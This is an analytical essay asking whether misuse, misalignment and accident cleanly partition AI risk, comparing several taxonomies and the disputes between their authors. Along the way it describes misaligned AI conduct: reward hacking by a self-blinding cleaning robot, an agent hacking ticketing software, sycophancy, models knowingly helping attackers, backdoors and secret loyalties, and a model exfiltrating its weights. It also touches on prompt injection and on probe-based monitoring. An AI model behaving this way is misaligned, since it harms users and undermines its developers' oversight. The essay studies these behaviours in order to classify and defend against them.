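# Do misuse, misalignment and accident form a coherent partition of AI risk?

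## What the three categories mean and what would make them a partition

People who study the harms of artificial intelligence (AI) often sort them by cause, and one common scheme has three categories. Misuse covers harm that a person intends, misalignment covers harm from an AI system that acts against its developer's intent, and accident covers harm that nobody intends. Versions of the scheme appear in company safety plans, policy essays and textbooks. The categories form a partition only if each harmful event belongs in exactly one of them, and the scheme's popularity does not establish that.

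Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes. Since April 2025, for instance, the US Federal Bureau of Investigation has recorded campaigns in which attackers use AI-generated voices to pose as senior government officials and try to get at their targets' accounts or money, a case retold in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). (Researchers in human factors, who study how people work with machines, use "misuse" for something quite different: relying too heavily on automation.)

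Misalignment occurs when an AI system causes harm for reasons in the system or its training that its developer would not endorse. Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, a Google DeepMind blog post about artificial general intelligence (AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks). A user asks an AI system to book cinema tickets, and the system hacks into the ticketing software to get seats that other people already hold. The user may never have thought to rule out hacking.

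An accident is harm that neither a person nor the AI system intended or knew of. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind that blog post, describes an AI agent (a system that acts with little human supervision) that runs a power grid. The agent overloads a transmission line and burns it out, without any way of knowing that the line needed maintenance.

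The three examples are easy to tell apart, but then their authors chose them to illustrate the categories.

### How the accident category split

The scheme began with two parts. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defines accidents as situations where a designer had an objective in mind but the finished system produced harmful and unexpected results. It sorts accidents by where the design process went wrong. The designer may write down the wrong objective function, the formal score the system learns to maximise. The designer may know the right objective but find it impractical to check often. Or the objective may be fine but the system may learn badly, because it has too little data or because the data differ from the conditions it later faces.

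"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot as its running example. If the robot is rewarded for an environment free of messes, it might switch off its vision so that it finds none. While experimenting with ways to mop, it might put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The paper classed both as accidents. Today the first is a standard example of misalignment, because the robot does exactly what it is rewarded for, while the second is closer to an accident in the narrow sense.

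In its closing survey of related topics, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al.) lists "abuse", the deliberate use of machine learning to attack or harm people. It distinguishes this from "security", where a criminal attacks someone else's legitimate system, for example by fooling a face recognition program. It also says that many of these topics overlap with accidents, so this first version of the division did not claim clean boundaries.

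Three years later, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, called the split between misuse and accident "a prevailing approach in the field", though they defined the two categories more loosely. Misuse covered any unethical use of AI, with malicious use as only the clearest case. Accidents were harms from AI systems behaving in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. They thought these two categories left a good deal out, and proposed adding structural risk, which is harm that arises from incentives and interactions among many actors and that changing one actor's behaviour would not have prevented.

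Misalignment was not a heading in either scheme, but in 2025 Shah and colleagues, with Dafoe among the co-authors, listed it as one of four areas, alongside misuse, mistakes and structural risks. In effect, they split the old accident category in two. Harm that the AI system in some broad sense knew would go against its developer's intent became misalignment, and the rest became mistakes.

### Where other writers put the same failure

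Not everyone has adopted this division, and those who have don't all use the same terms. Google DeepMind's own blog post uses "accidents" where the paper uses "mistakes". A reader who comes from the 2016 paper will expect "accidents" to include the robot that blinds itself, but Dragan and colleagues classify that kind of failure as misalignment. Other work still uses the older sense. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) keeps the 2016 definition of an accident and matches three of the original problems to real cases to find what the framework misses. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a chapter on "accidental catastrophe" opens with specification failure, where a system satisfies the stated criterion but violates what its designers wanted. "Accidental" there means only that nobody wanted the harm, so a system can carry out its task effectively and still cause an accident.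 In this usage, misalignment of that kind is a type of accident.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of a textbook on AI safety, has three main categories: misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. It lists accidents instead among the "risk amplifiers", conditions such as competitive pressure that make every other risk more likely and more severe.

The most official of these schemes has neither misalignment nor accident as a heading. More than 100 independent experts, with an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and intergovernmental organisations, contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). They use malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include everyday unreliability, such as invented facts and faulty code, and also loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear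 path to regaining it. Misalignment enters as a propensity that makes loss of control more likely. Systemic risks are those that follow from widespread deployment across society and the economy. (The European Union's AI Act uses the same phrase differently, for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models.)

If one applies each set of definitions to the self-blinding robot, the label changes while the facts stay put.

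| Source | Main categories | Where the self-blinding robot goes |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | Accidents, with abuse as a separate topic | Accident |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse, accident, structural | Accident |
| Shah and colleagues | Misuse, misalignment, mistakes, structural | Misalignment |
| Grey and Segerie | Misuse, misalignment, systemic | Misalignment |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malicious use, malfunctions, systemic | Malfunction |

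The term "misalignment" is also ambiguous about whose intentions count. Shah and colleagues mean the developer's, while the cinema example seems to mean the user's. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* allows for the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on context. A developer and a user can want different things, so whether an event counts as misalignment can depend on whose intentions are used.

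In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) surveyed the wider literature on catastrophic AI risks and found the choice of categories "fairly subjective". The newest rival scheme, from a November 2026 World Internet Conference report, gives some support to that finding. It sorts risks by their impact into five areas: misuse and crime, information integrity, critical systems, social cognition and structure, and catastrophic and existential risks.

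The three categories could still be coherent, since people can divide one field in several sound ways and use different names for the same part. But a sentence such as "most AI harm is accidental" has no fixed meaning until the writer defines "accidental".

### What a partition is

A partition divides a collection so that every case falls into exactly one category. The ABO blood groups are an example. A person's red blood cells may or may not carry antigen A, and may or may not carry antigen B. The four possible combinations are the groups A, B, AB and O, so everyone belongs to exactly one group. People with both antigens belong to AB, rather than to both A and B.

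Sorting hospital patients into smokers, diabetics and people over 65 would not partition them. A 70-year-old diabetic who smokes belongs in all three groups, and a 30-year-old with a broken wrist who neither smokes nor has diabetes belongs in none.

Let X be the set of all cases and C₁, C₂ and C₃ the categories. The categories partition X if no two of them share a case (Cᵢ ∩ Cⱼ = ∅ whenever i ≠ j) and together they contain every case in X (C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ C₃ = X). The cases should be single harmful events rather than broad topics. The topic "cyberattacks" falls into two categories, because cyberattacks can come from a criminal with an AI tool or from a misaligned system, but that doesn't show that any single attack belongs to both.

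Five tests bear on whether misuse, misalignment and accident do the job.

1. One principle of division. All the categories should answer the same question, as the blood groups do. The World Internet Conference scheme stumbles here, since it sorts by impact and yet defines its first area by malicious use, which is a cause. For misuse, misalignment and accident the natural question is who, if anyone, intended the harm. It is less obvious that misalignment, with its reference to reasons inside a system, answers that question in the way misuse does.

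2. No overlap. No event should belong in two categories. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows how hard this is to arrange. Its section on manipulation stands under malicious use but also discusses harms, such as dependence on AI, that arise unintentionally. Its chapter on malfunctions has a box on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a website or database and so hijacks an AI agent that reads them. The agent fails, and somebody meant it to.

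3. No gaps. Every harmful event needs a category. Zwetsloot and Dafoe pressed this complaint against the two-way split. One can always close a gap by declaring that "accident" means everything left over, but the leftovers may then have little in common.

4. Agreement between classifiers. Two informed people who work separately from the same facts should choose the same category. Only a trial can establish this. Definitions that look flawless on paper may still fail it, because intent and knowledge are hard to observe in people and harder in software.

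5. Guidance on remedies. Knowing the category should say something about what to do next. Chin, for example, pairs intentional harm with measures such as checks on who the customers are, and unintentional harm with analysis of what caused the failure.

The second and third tests restate the definition of a partition. The others cover whether the partition is principled, workable and worth having, and a scheme can pass some of them while failing badly on the rest. For example, sorting AI incidents by the day of the week on which they began would follow one principle, leave no overlaps or gaps and cause very little disagreement, but nobody would learn anything about prevention from it.

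### Why a scheme can fail as a partition and still be useful

The hospital's three groups make a sensible checklist before surgery, even though they fail as a partition of patients. Each item calls for its own precautions, and the 70-year-old diabetic smoker gets all of them. The overlap leads to a little duplicated effort at most.

Several of the scheme's users defend it in this way. Shah and colleagues write that their four areas are "not a categorization" because they are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. They imagine a misaligned AI system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy its model weights, the learned numbers that make up the system, out of the company's control. For such mixed cases, they advise starting with both the safeguards against misuse and the safeguards against misalignment. Grey and Segerie expect most real risks to combine several causes, but keep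 the categories to aid explanation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes a similar disclaimer. Examples of overlap therefore do not refute these writers, since they do not claim that the categories are mutually exclusive.

Other uses, most plainly counting, do need a partition. The World Internet Conference report cites a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which logged about 2,700 media-reported AI incidents and hazards in 2024 and about 4,600 in 2025. Anyone who wants to know what share of that rise was misuse has to put each event in only one category. Otherwise the shares add up to more than 100 per cent, or they depend on which label the person coding the events preferred. An organisation that assigns each incident to a single team also needs a partition.

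Calling a scheme a checklist also doesn't excuse every fault in it. Of the two admissions in those disclaimers, "not exhaustive" is the more serious, because a hazard that appears under no heading may not be examined until it has done its damage, while one that appears under two headings is just examined twice.

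## The case for sorting AI risks by who intends the harm

Shah and colleagues sought to group the risks of advanced AI by the defences they call for. They argue that the best guide is which actor, if any, has bad intent. Sorting by topic, such as cyberattacks or loss of control, puts together risks that need quite different defences.

Shah and colleagues use loss of control as an example. The first International AI Safety Report treated it as a single topic with three forms, but Shah and colleagues classify each form differently. They count it as misuse when a person deliberately sets an AI system loose, as misalignment when a system slips out of control although nobody wanted it to, and as a structural risk when people hand over one decision after another until they no longer steer the outcome. They expect the defences against a person who deliberately sets a system loose to resemble those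 against a terrorist who wants an AI system's help with a weapon. Those defences would do much less against a system that escapes by itself.

### Why the defences differ

An adversary searches for a system's weak points, while ordinary users hit them only by chance. Suppose one input in a million makes a system do something harmful. If people send it a thousand unrelated requests a day, the harmful input will turn up about once every three years. Someone who wants the harm can search for that input and then use it repeatedly. Tests on typical inputs are therefore decent evidence about accidents but poor evidence about attacks. Shah and colleagues conclude that standard safety engineering can drastically reduce the risk where there is no adversary.

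Malicious users and misaligned models call for different defences. A malicious user is an outsider who needs access to the system's abilities, so the developer tries to block that access. It can check whether the model has dangerous abilities at all, teach it to refuse harmful requests, watch for suspicious use, reserve some abilities for vetted customers and guard the weights against theft. A misaligned model already has the abilities. Against this danger, Shah and colleagues rely first on training under good oversight, with AI systems helping people to judge outputs they could not judge alone. If that fails, the developer treats the model like an untrusted employee, with narrow permissions and close monitoring.

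The remedies differ most over how capable the model should be. Shah and colleagues trace mistakes to a lack of ability or information, so a major part of their remedy is to make AI systems more capable. That would increase the risk of misuse, since the simplest argument that nobody can misuse a model to cause a catastrophe is that the model isn't good enough to help. Greater ability also makes it easier for a misaligned model to plan around its overseers. A developer who mistook an attack for a model error and responded by making the model more capable might help the next attacker. This is probably the best argument for the categories, because it shows that mislabeling a harm can increase the risk as well as waste effort.

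The categories also differ in what an investigator needs to know. Shah and colleagues regard misalignment as a property of the model, so an investigator can assess it for any given input by examining the model alone. Assessing misuse or mistakes requires knowing how and where people are using the model.

Other writers divide the risks similarly. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) assigns unintended behaviour to "safety" and deliberate attacks to "security". It uses "misuse" in both categories, even for a person who relies on a chatbot's false medical advice, which is close to the term's human-factors sense of over-reliance. Grey and Segerie sort risks by who or what bears the main responsibility, to find points where somebody could intervene. How closely remedies follow the labels in practice is an empirical question, but the reasoning is sound enough to make the definitions worth testing.

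### What a system "knows"

The scheme requires distinguishing misaligned conduct from a mistake, but "intent" is an awkward word for software. Shah and colleagues use knowledge instead, and explain what a system "knows" in terms of the reasons for its outputs.

Behaviour is misaligned if it causes harm for intrinsic reasons that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the AI system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or its training process. A factor qualifies if researchers could train a probe to predict it, even if the system cannot put it into words. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a text.

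An extrinsic reason for harm is one that lies outside the AI system. Shah and colleagues give the example of a system that makes a normally funny joke about death to a user who is at a funeral. The joke is a mistake because the harm depends on the funeral, which nobody had told the system about.

This notion of knowledge is broad enough to cover loan software that is biased against minority groups, if some part of the model changes its evaluation according to the applicant's protected status. It also covers an assistant that flatters users. In one experiment that Shah and colleagues describe, a model's verdict on an argument matched the user's stated view 80% of the time. The notion even covers a trading system that "honestly believes" its insider trading is legitimate, because training rewarded undetected fraud. Shah and colleagues compare these cases to a person's unconscious biases.

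None of these systems needs to intend harm. So a scheme that supposedly sorts by intent identifies misuse by what a person wanted, but misalignment by whether the cause of the harm lies inside the system. This counts against the scheme on the first of the five tests, which requires a single principle of division.

Its defenders can reasonably answer that the definition fits the remedy. If the bad reason is inside the system, then overseers who knew everything the system knows, and judged it correctly, could catch every misaligned output. Shah and colleagues call this informed oversight. It would not help if a system designed a new compound without suspecting its destructive properties. The boundary between misalignment and mistakes therefore has a practical purpose, although "who has bad intent" describes it poorly.

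The boundary between mistakes and misalignment is also harder to find than the funeral example suggests. In Shah and colleagues' other everyday example of a mistake, an AI system fails to recognise sarcasm and passes on, as serious advice, the suggestion that glue will help cheese stick to pizza. The system in the funeral example lacked information, whereas this one had the words but couldn't read them properly. If researchers later trained a probe that could detect the sarcasm from the system's activations, then by the paper's test the system would have "known" that the advice was a joke. The case would then look like misalignment, though nothing about the event had changed.

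Probes also cannot easily establish that a system did not know something, because a probe may fail only because it is a bad probe. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones until the researchers changed the design. A successful probe needs careful interpretation too, since a powerful enough probe might work out the answer itself from other information in the activations. The funeral case avoids these problems, because no probe can recover a fact that never reached the system. The definition works best where the system lacked the information, and worst where it had the information and handled it badly.

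### Why a mistake has to be quick

Shah and colleagues add that a mistake must come from a relatively short sequence of outputs, which separates mistakes from structural risks. Over a short sequence, one can treat the surrounding society as fixed and trace the harm to particular outputs, as with the agent that burns out a transmission line. Over months or years, people and institutions react to the system and to each other, and in principle have plenty of time to correct its course. If the harm happens anyway, an explanation has to include why nobody stopped it. Shah and colleagues give no cutoff in outputs or days, so borderline cases are a matter of judgement.

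In *On Google's Safety Plan*, the blogger thezvi describes a case that is hard to classify under this rule. A person defers to an AI system so often that they gradually lose control of their own life, without any particular misuse or misalignment. This happens too slowly to be a mistake. It is not obviously a structural risk either, because the paper's summary defines those by dynamics among multiple people, organisations or AI systems, and this case involves one person and one assistant. But the paper's fuller discussion includes harms at the individual level, such as AI companions that distract people from more genuine relationships. On that broader reading, the case counts as a structural risk, and the gap is mainly due to how the summary is worded.

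### Three questions and eight combinations

One way to test the definitions is to ask three yes/no questions about a harmful event: did the developer intend the harm, did the user intend it, and did the model "know", in the broad sense, that its output would cause it? A user here is anyone other than the developer who makes requests of the system, modifies it or deploys it, which follows the paper's description of misuse. The answers can combine in eight ways.

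| Developer intends harm? | User intends harm? | Model "knows"? | Example | Definitions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | A joke about death reaches a user at a funeral | Mistake (or structural risk, if the harm builds up slowly) |
| No | No | Yes | An agent asked for cinema tickets hacks the ticketing software | Misalignment |
| No | Yes | No | An attacker obtains code with a request that any security engineer might make | Misuse |
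| No | Yes | Yes | A model recognises a forbidden request for help with an attack, and helps | Misuse and misalignment |
| Yes | No | No | A developer feeds false readings to a model that runs a customer's factory | None |
| Yes | No | Yes | A developer trains a model to work secretly against its customers | None |
| Yes | Yes | No | A developer and a customer plan a fraud and give the model harmless-looking pieces of it | None |
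| Yes | Yes | Yes | A developer builds a system for scam calls, and criminals rent it | None |

In a partition, every row of the table would fit exactly one category, but here one row fits two and four fit none. The number of rows does not show how many events fall into each. The lower half of the table may describe very few cases, because most developers do not want their products to hurt anyone.

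### When a model knowingly helps an attacker

Suppose a user asks a model for help with a cyberattack. The developer has forbidden such help and the model's internal state marks the request as an attack, but the model complies. This is misuse, because the user has used the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. It also appears to be misalignment, since the model knowingly caused harm that the developer did not intend.

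This overlap may be common, and some of the evidence comes from Google DeepMind. Kramár and colleagues, including Shah, trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect prompts that seek help with cyberattacks. Their best probes performed about as well as a language model asked to judge the same prompts, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and the work informed probes that the company now runs on Gemini. The researchers present the probes as a defence against misuse, yet the 2025 paper uses the same kind of tool to define what a model knows. Whenever a probe could have flagged a request that the model went along with, the event seems to satisfy both definitions. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* supports the same conclusion with experiments in which models internally represented a request as harmful and still complied.

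Some misuse falls outside this overlap. Kramár and colleagues point out that harmful prompts in this field look very similar to common and valuable requests from people who defend computer systems. If an attacker and a defender type the same words, they differ only in purpose, which the model has no access to. The attacker's request is then misuse alone. The overlap covers the more flagrant requests, where the text reveals the purpose.

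The paper's working definition of misalignment does not require hostility, or it could not cover biased loan software. An obedient model can therefore meet it even when all the bad intent is the user's. A defender of the scheme could object that such a model is not an adversary. That is right in ordinary language, and the paper's own diagram names an adversarial AI as the key driver of misalignment. But the paper's definition of a mistake requires that the user did not ask for or intend the harm, and its definition of misalignment has no similar clause to exclude the obedient model.

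At least one developer's practice suggests that the double label is reasonable. In its September 2026 alignment assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that the model cooperates with human misuse somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. In its assessment of another model, Anthropic covers malicious use in a separate section and also measures cooperation with misuse under alignment. When a user asks for help with an attack and the model agrees, the request and the agreement are separate failures, and a developer would want to know about both.

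### Harm that the developer wants

The lower half of the table is empty because none of the definitions covers harm that the developer intends. Misuse and misalignment go against what the developer wants, mistakes have consequences the developer did not intend, and structural risks are harms that no human or AI system intends. Under these definitions, a model that secretly works for its developer against its customers would count as aligned.

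Researchers take this possibility seriously. *AI Integrity* (2026) examines backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger, and secret loyalties, where a model covertly serves one person or group. It notes that insiders already know a company's systems and the gaps in its monitoring. It recommends particular scrutiny of executives at the leading AI companies, who may face unprecedented temptation or pressure to subvert a very powerful system if capabilities suddenly jump. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in its analysis of misalignment, argues separately that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" is low. That phrase contradicts itself under Shah and colleagues' definition if the developer is the one who engineers the misalignment.

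Some of these cases do fit the scheme if "the developer" means the company rather than any individual in it. An employee who plants a backdoor against company policy is then committing misuse, because they have modified the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. This argument is weaker when the culprit is more senior. If the chief executive orders the backdoor and the staff build it, it is hard to say whose wishes it violates.

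Two copies of a model could contain the same backdoor, one planted by an outsider who tampered with the training data and the other by the developer. The copies would behave identically and do the same damage to the customer. Yet the outsider's backdoor meets the definitions of both misuse and misalignment, while the developer's meets none of the definitions.

Shah and colleagues could reasonably leave the developer off the list of adversaries, because they were writing a plan for one company, and safeguards under a developer's own control would not stop that developer. Intended harm is also not always wrongdoing. A lawful weapon that hits its intended target belongs in the last row too. But a regulator or the keeper of an incident database can't assume that the developer is innocent. The customer with the backdoored model needs much the same inspection of the model's hidden behaviour whether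 or not the developer is innocent, but if it isn't, somebody else has to carry out the inspection.

### Whether combining the defences is enough

Shah and colleagues never claimed that their risk areas form a partition. For cases that involve more than one area, they advise combining the defences for each, and they add that some combinations may need defences of their own.

This is good advice for the case where a model knowingly helps an attacker. The developer should restrict the user and also find out why the model complied. The paper's defences against misuse already include training the model to refuse, so a team that noticed only the misuse would still do some of the work needed on the model.

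The advice does assume that defences against one danger don't weaken defences against another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although in principle some approaches would not. If they are right, a developer facing both dangers has to weigh one set of defences against the other.

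A more serious weakness is that the advice covers only cases that belong to several areas, while harm that the developer wants belongs to none, so there is nothing to combine. The three questions also omit people who mean well but make mistakes. For instance, in the four break-ins that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines, a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet during tests, and asking about intent would not reveal that. The blogger thezvi suggests widening "mistakes" to include human ones.

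That critic is fairly relaxed about the gaps. He calls the scheme "a taxonomy of fault", thinks it is close to complete if one reads the four areas broadly, and expects that a world that had dealt with all four could probably survive long enough to fix the rest. He considers narrow definitions the bigger danger, and the developer clause makes the definition of "misuse" narrow in this way.

Dragan and colleagues already use a broader definition in the blog post that accompanied the paper. They define misuse as a human's deliberate use of an AI system for harmful purposes, without mentioning the developer's wishes. Grey and Segerie define misuse similarly, and add that misalignment occurs despite good human intentions. These definitions support a rule that puts every row of the table in one category. If any person intended the harm, the event is misuse. If nobody intended it but the model knew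 of it, the event is misalignment. Everything else is a mistake or a structural risk, depending on how slowly the harm developed.

The rule removes the overlap and fills the empty rows, but it puts six of the eight combinations under misuse. One of them is the secretly disloyal model, against which the usual defence of letting the developer control access is useless. Another is the model that knowingly helped an attacker, and the label no longer records that the model itself failed. Shah and colleagues sorted by intent so that the category would show which defence to use, and in these cases the rule's label doesn't. An organisation that needs one label per event could still adopt the rule if it also recorded the answers to the three questions.

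## The case that incentives and negligence escape the categories

Sorting AI risks by what the developer, user and model intended or knew leaves out the pressures they were under and the care they took. Some critics think this omission matters more than any overlap between the categories. Incentives can make harm likely even when everyone involved is competent and well-meaning, whereas negligence means that somebody could have seen the danger and did too little about it.

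### Causes before the last step

Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that the split between misuse and accident directs attention to the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Policymakers then concentrate on that step too, with ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culprits, though earlier steps may offer better chances to intervene.

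Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. According to one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which contributed to a war that grew largely out of defensive decisions. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. But if this interpretation is right, the railways helped cause enormous harm even though nobody misused them and the trains ran as intended.

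To identify structural causes, Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask what would happen if one agent behaved differently. Changing a malicious person's motives or access could greatly reduce the chance of misuse, as could a more patient, competent or cautious engineer the chance of an accident. Where the risk is structural, changing one agent would leave the chance of harm about the same. They compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

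The avalanche also shows why the test is hard to use in a partition, which has to sort single events, because the test describes a situation over time. If a particular skier had stayed at home, that day's avalanche might not have happened, but the slope would still have been dangerous the next day. The skier affected the event but hardly changed the level of risk. The same is true of some plain misuse. Arresting one fraudster who clones voices prevents that person's frauds, but if dozens of others are ready to call the same victims, the victims are not much safer.

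The result also depends on who counts as an agent. A legislature can sometimes change a risk by itself, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommend regulation and legal liability to address pressures within one country. So "agent" has to mean one of the competitors rather than an authority above them. Countries have no such authority above them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who expected the US to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from the weapons' speed.

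Structure and AI can affect each other. AI that tracks missiles and submarines might make a country doubt that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, and so tempt it to strike first in a crisis. The resulting war need not involve any AI system. In the other direction, competition can make developers take risks, as when Uber engineers disabled an emergency brake before the fatal crash of 2018. Harm of this second kind often looks like an ordinary accident.

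Shah and colleagues instead identify structural risks by how slowly the harm develops, so an event can be structural by one criterion but not the other. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, discusses the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when US share prices plunged within minutes, partly because of misread signals from trading algorithms. The crash was too fast to be structural by Shah and colleagues' criterion, even if no single trader's restraint would have made the market safe.

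### When somebody knew of the danger

Krueger (2023) makes the complaint about negligence in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, where "x-risk" means existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly and negligently, without accounting for the harm to others. He regards this as the default for any technology with large side effects, unless regulation prevents it.

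Krueger argues that if a disaster follows, neither "accident" nor "misuse" describes it well. "Accident" makes a "painfully obvious" risk sound unpredictable, which excuses the people who should have known better. "Misuse" suggests a supervillain who destroys the world on purpose, which almost nobody wants to do. He thinks most people are merely somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit.

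Lawyers have terms for the cases between intent and accident. A comment on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (Clarke, with Jess Whittlestone, 2022) lists five degrees: intent, oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of a side effect), negligence (a chance one should have known about), and an accident that nobody could have been expected to foresee. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) calls a company that uses AI reckless if it runs a system despite clear evidence that the system is unreliable, and negligent if it fails to maintain a reasonable standard of care, even without consciously ignoring a particular risk.

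Whether these cases fall outside the three categories depends on the definition of an accident. Suppose a hospital's AI system recommends the wrong treatment because doctors passed on a crucial fact aloud and nobody entered it in the digital records, so the system could not have known it. The table below keeps this event the same and varies only what the system's developer wanted or knew beforehand.

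| The developer's position | Legal term | Label under Shah and colleagues | Label under Grey and Segerie |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wanted patients to come to harm | Intent | None | Misuse |
| It was sure some would, and sold the system anyway | Oblique intent | Mistake | None |
| It knew of a serious chance, and sold the system anyway | Recklessness | Mistake | None |
| It never checked how doctors share information, as a careful company would have | Negligence | Mistake | None |
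| Even a careful company would not have expected the problem | Accident | Mistake | Accident |

Shah and colleagues' definition of a mistake does not depend on what the developer knew or should have known, so it gives four very different degrees of fault the same label. Grey and Segerie say that accidents happen despite developers' good intentions and reasonable safety practices. Harm caused by a careless developer therefore fits no category, since the harm is not deliberate and the system did not knowingly act against anyone.

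Grey and Segerie's leading example does not fit their definition well. They present the space shuttle Challenger disaster as a routine launch that failed because of an O-ring seal. Shah and colleagues cite it as a case where upper management did not take concerns from lower levels seriously enough. If they are right, the disaster was much closer to what Krueger has in mind than to bad luck.

The gap is narrower if an accident is any harm that nobody intended or knew of, because negligent harm then counts as an accident. Oblique intent still has no category, because the developer knew of the harm without aiming at it. Recklessness is unclear, because the developer knew that harm might happen but not that it would. So Krueger has found a real gap, but its size depends on how "accident" is defined.

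### What people hear in the word "accident"

Many replies to Krueger's post dispute what the word "accident" implies. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, associates it with painfully obvious risks that nobody mitigated, because industrial accidents are usually like that. Rohin Shah, lead author of the Google DeepMind paper, points out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, adds that President Carter's commission on the "accident" at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant assigned plenty of blame.

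Insurance offers a practical reason to use "accident" for unintended harm, including harm that more care could have prevented. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) contrasts accidents with intentional attacks and misuse, because those who cause harm cannot buy insurance against their own deliberate wrongdoing. Insurers can reward a developer for taking more care, which would be pointless if "accident" meant harm that no care could prevent.

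On the other side, Olivier Coutu reports in the thread that road safety specialists are abandoning "accident" because it suggests that nobody is at fault. For *How members of the public interpret the word accident*, Girasek (1999) interviewed 943 American adults by telephone and found that the word most strongly conveyed lack of intent, which favours Byrnes's reading. But it also conveyed unpredictability, as Krueger fears.

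Girasek's later review, *Does Scientific Evidence Support a Ban on Using the Word "Accident"?*, summarised eleven studies from seven countries. Between 56% and 89% of respondents considered events that cause injury preventable, even though the researchers had used the word "accident". The studies concerned everyday injuries, so they cannot show how an AI researcher or a minister would interpret the word. But they make it unlikely that the word "accident" alone persuades people that an event could not have been prevented.

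Replacing the word "accident" has drawbacks too. Rob Bensinger, also in the thread, considers "recklessness" and predicts that researchers who do not feel reckless would decide the warning was meant for somebody else. The discussion might also shift from the properties of the AI system to the developers' psychology. Bensinger's main complaint about "accident" is that it sounds minor.

Shah objects that "structural" excuses people more than "accident" does, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger calls this a good point, and answers that talk of accidents makes people think developers need only be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful. The charge that developers are negligent is compatible with the charge that their incentives are bad, but these are separate claims, and Krueger's post conflates them. If delivery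 targets push every driver in a company to speed, a driver who hits somebody is still negligent, but replacing that driver will not make the roads much safer.

### The disagreement that remains

Byrnes tests how much of the dispute is about the word "accident" by asking whether Krueger would still object if it were replaced everywhere with a phrase meaning an incident that the people who started the AGI did not specifically intend and desire. Krueger says he would, because the phrase still assumes that there is one AGI program to be started, which excludes many possible risks. So part of the disagreement is about how a catastrophe would come about.

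The case for keeping some such distinction is strong. Byrnes distinguishes an AGI that kills everyone against the wishes of the people who turned it on from one that kills everyone because they wanted it to. He finds that newcomers to the subject assume he means the deliberate version, even after he has repeatedly said otherwise. Krueger himself grants that the distinction was probably a useful simplification in 2016, when Amodei and colleagues wanted to show that misuse was not the only danger.

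Bensinger thinks that whether the developers intended the outcome is a very natural question, whatever the answers are called. If someone tries to become a dictator with an AGI but fails to align it, he counts the result as an accident, because the person's wishes made no difference to what the AGI did. The same event might count as misuse under a rule that covers every case where somebody meant harm, since the would-be dictator did mean harm, though not the harm that resulted. Krueger raises a related ambiguity when he asks whether "intend" means seeking an outcome, or merely acting when one knows or could predict it.

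Byrnes gives the best counterexample to the split between misuse and accident. In his scenario, two countries each tell an AGI to win a war, and together the two systems wipe out humanity. Each system did what its own generals wanted, though no general wanted extinction. Byrnes counts this as neither an accident nor misuse, and agrees with Krueger that the two do not make a good dichotomy for existential risk from AGI. Krueger later added to his post that he objects mainly to the dichotomy and less to either word.

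Byrnes and Krueger still differ over how much the exceptions matter. Byrnes thinks the central danger is a power-seeking AGI that acts against its designers' wishes, and that cases like the war are mostly exceptions that can be set aside. Krueger thinks the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. Neither offers evidence about the proportions.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 international experts, lends some support to Krueger's mechanism. The experts tended to assign responsibility for AI risks to different groups from those they considered most vulnerable. The study infers a moral hazard, in which competition discourages those responsible from taking precautions while others bear much of the harm. This helps explain careless deployment, but it does not show that incentives account for most of the danger.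 The study also lists misalignment, which involves the AI system itself, among the severe risks.

### A fourth category or a level of explanation

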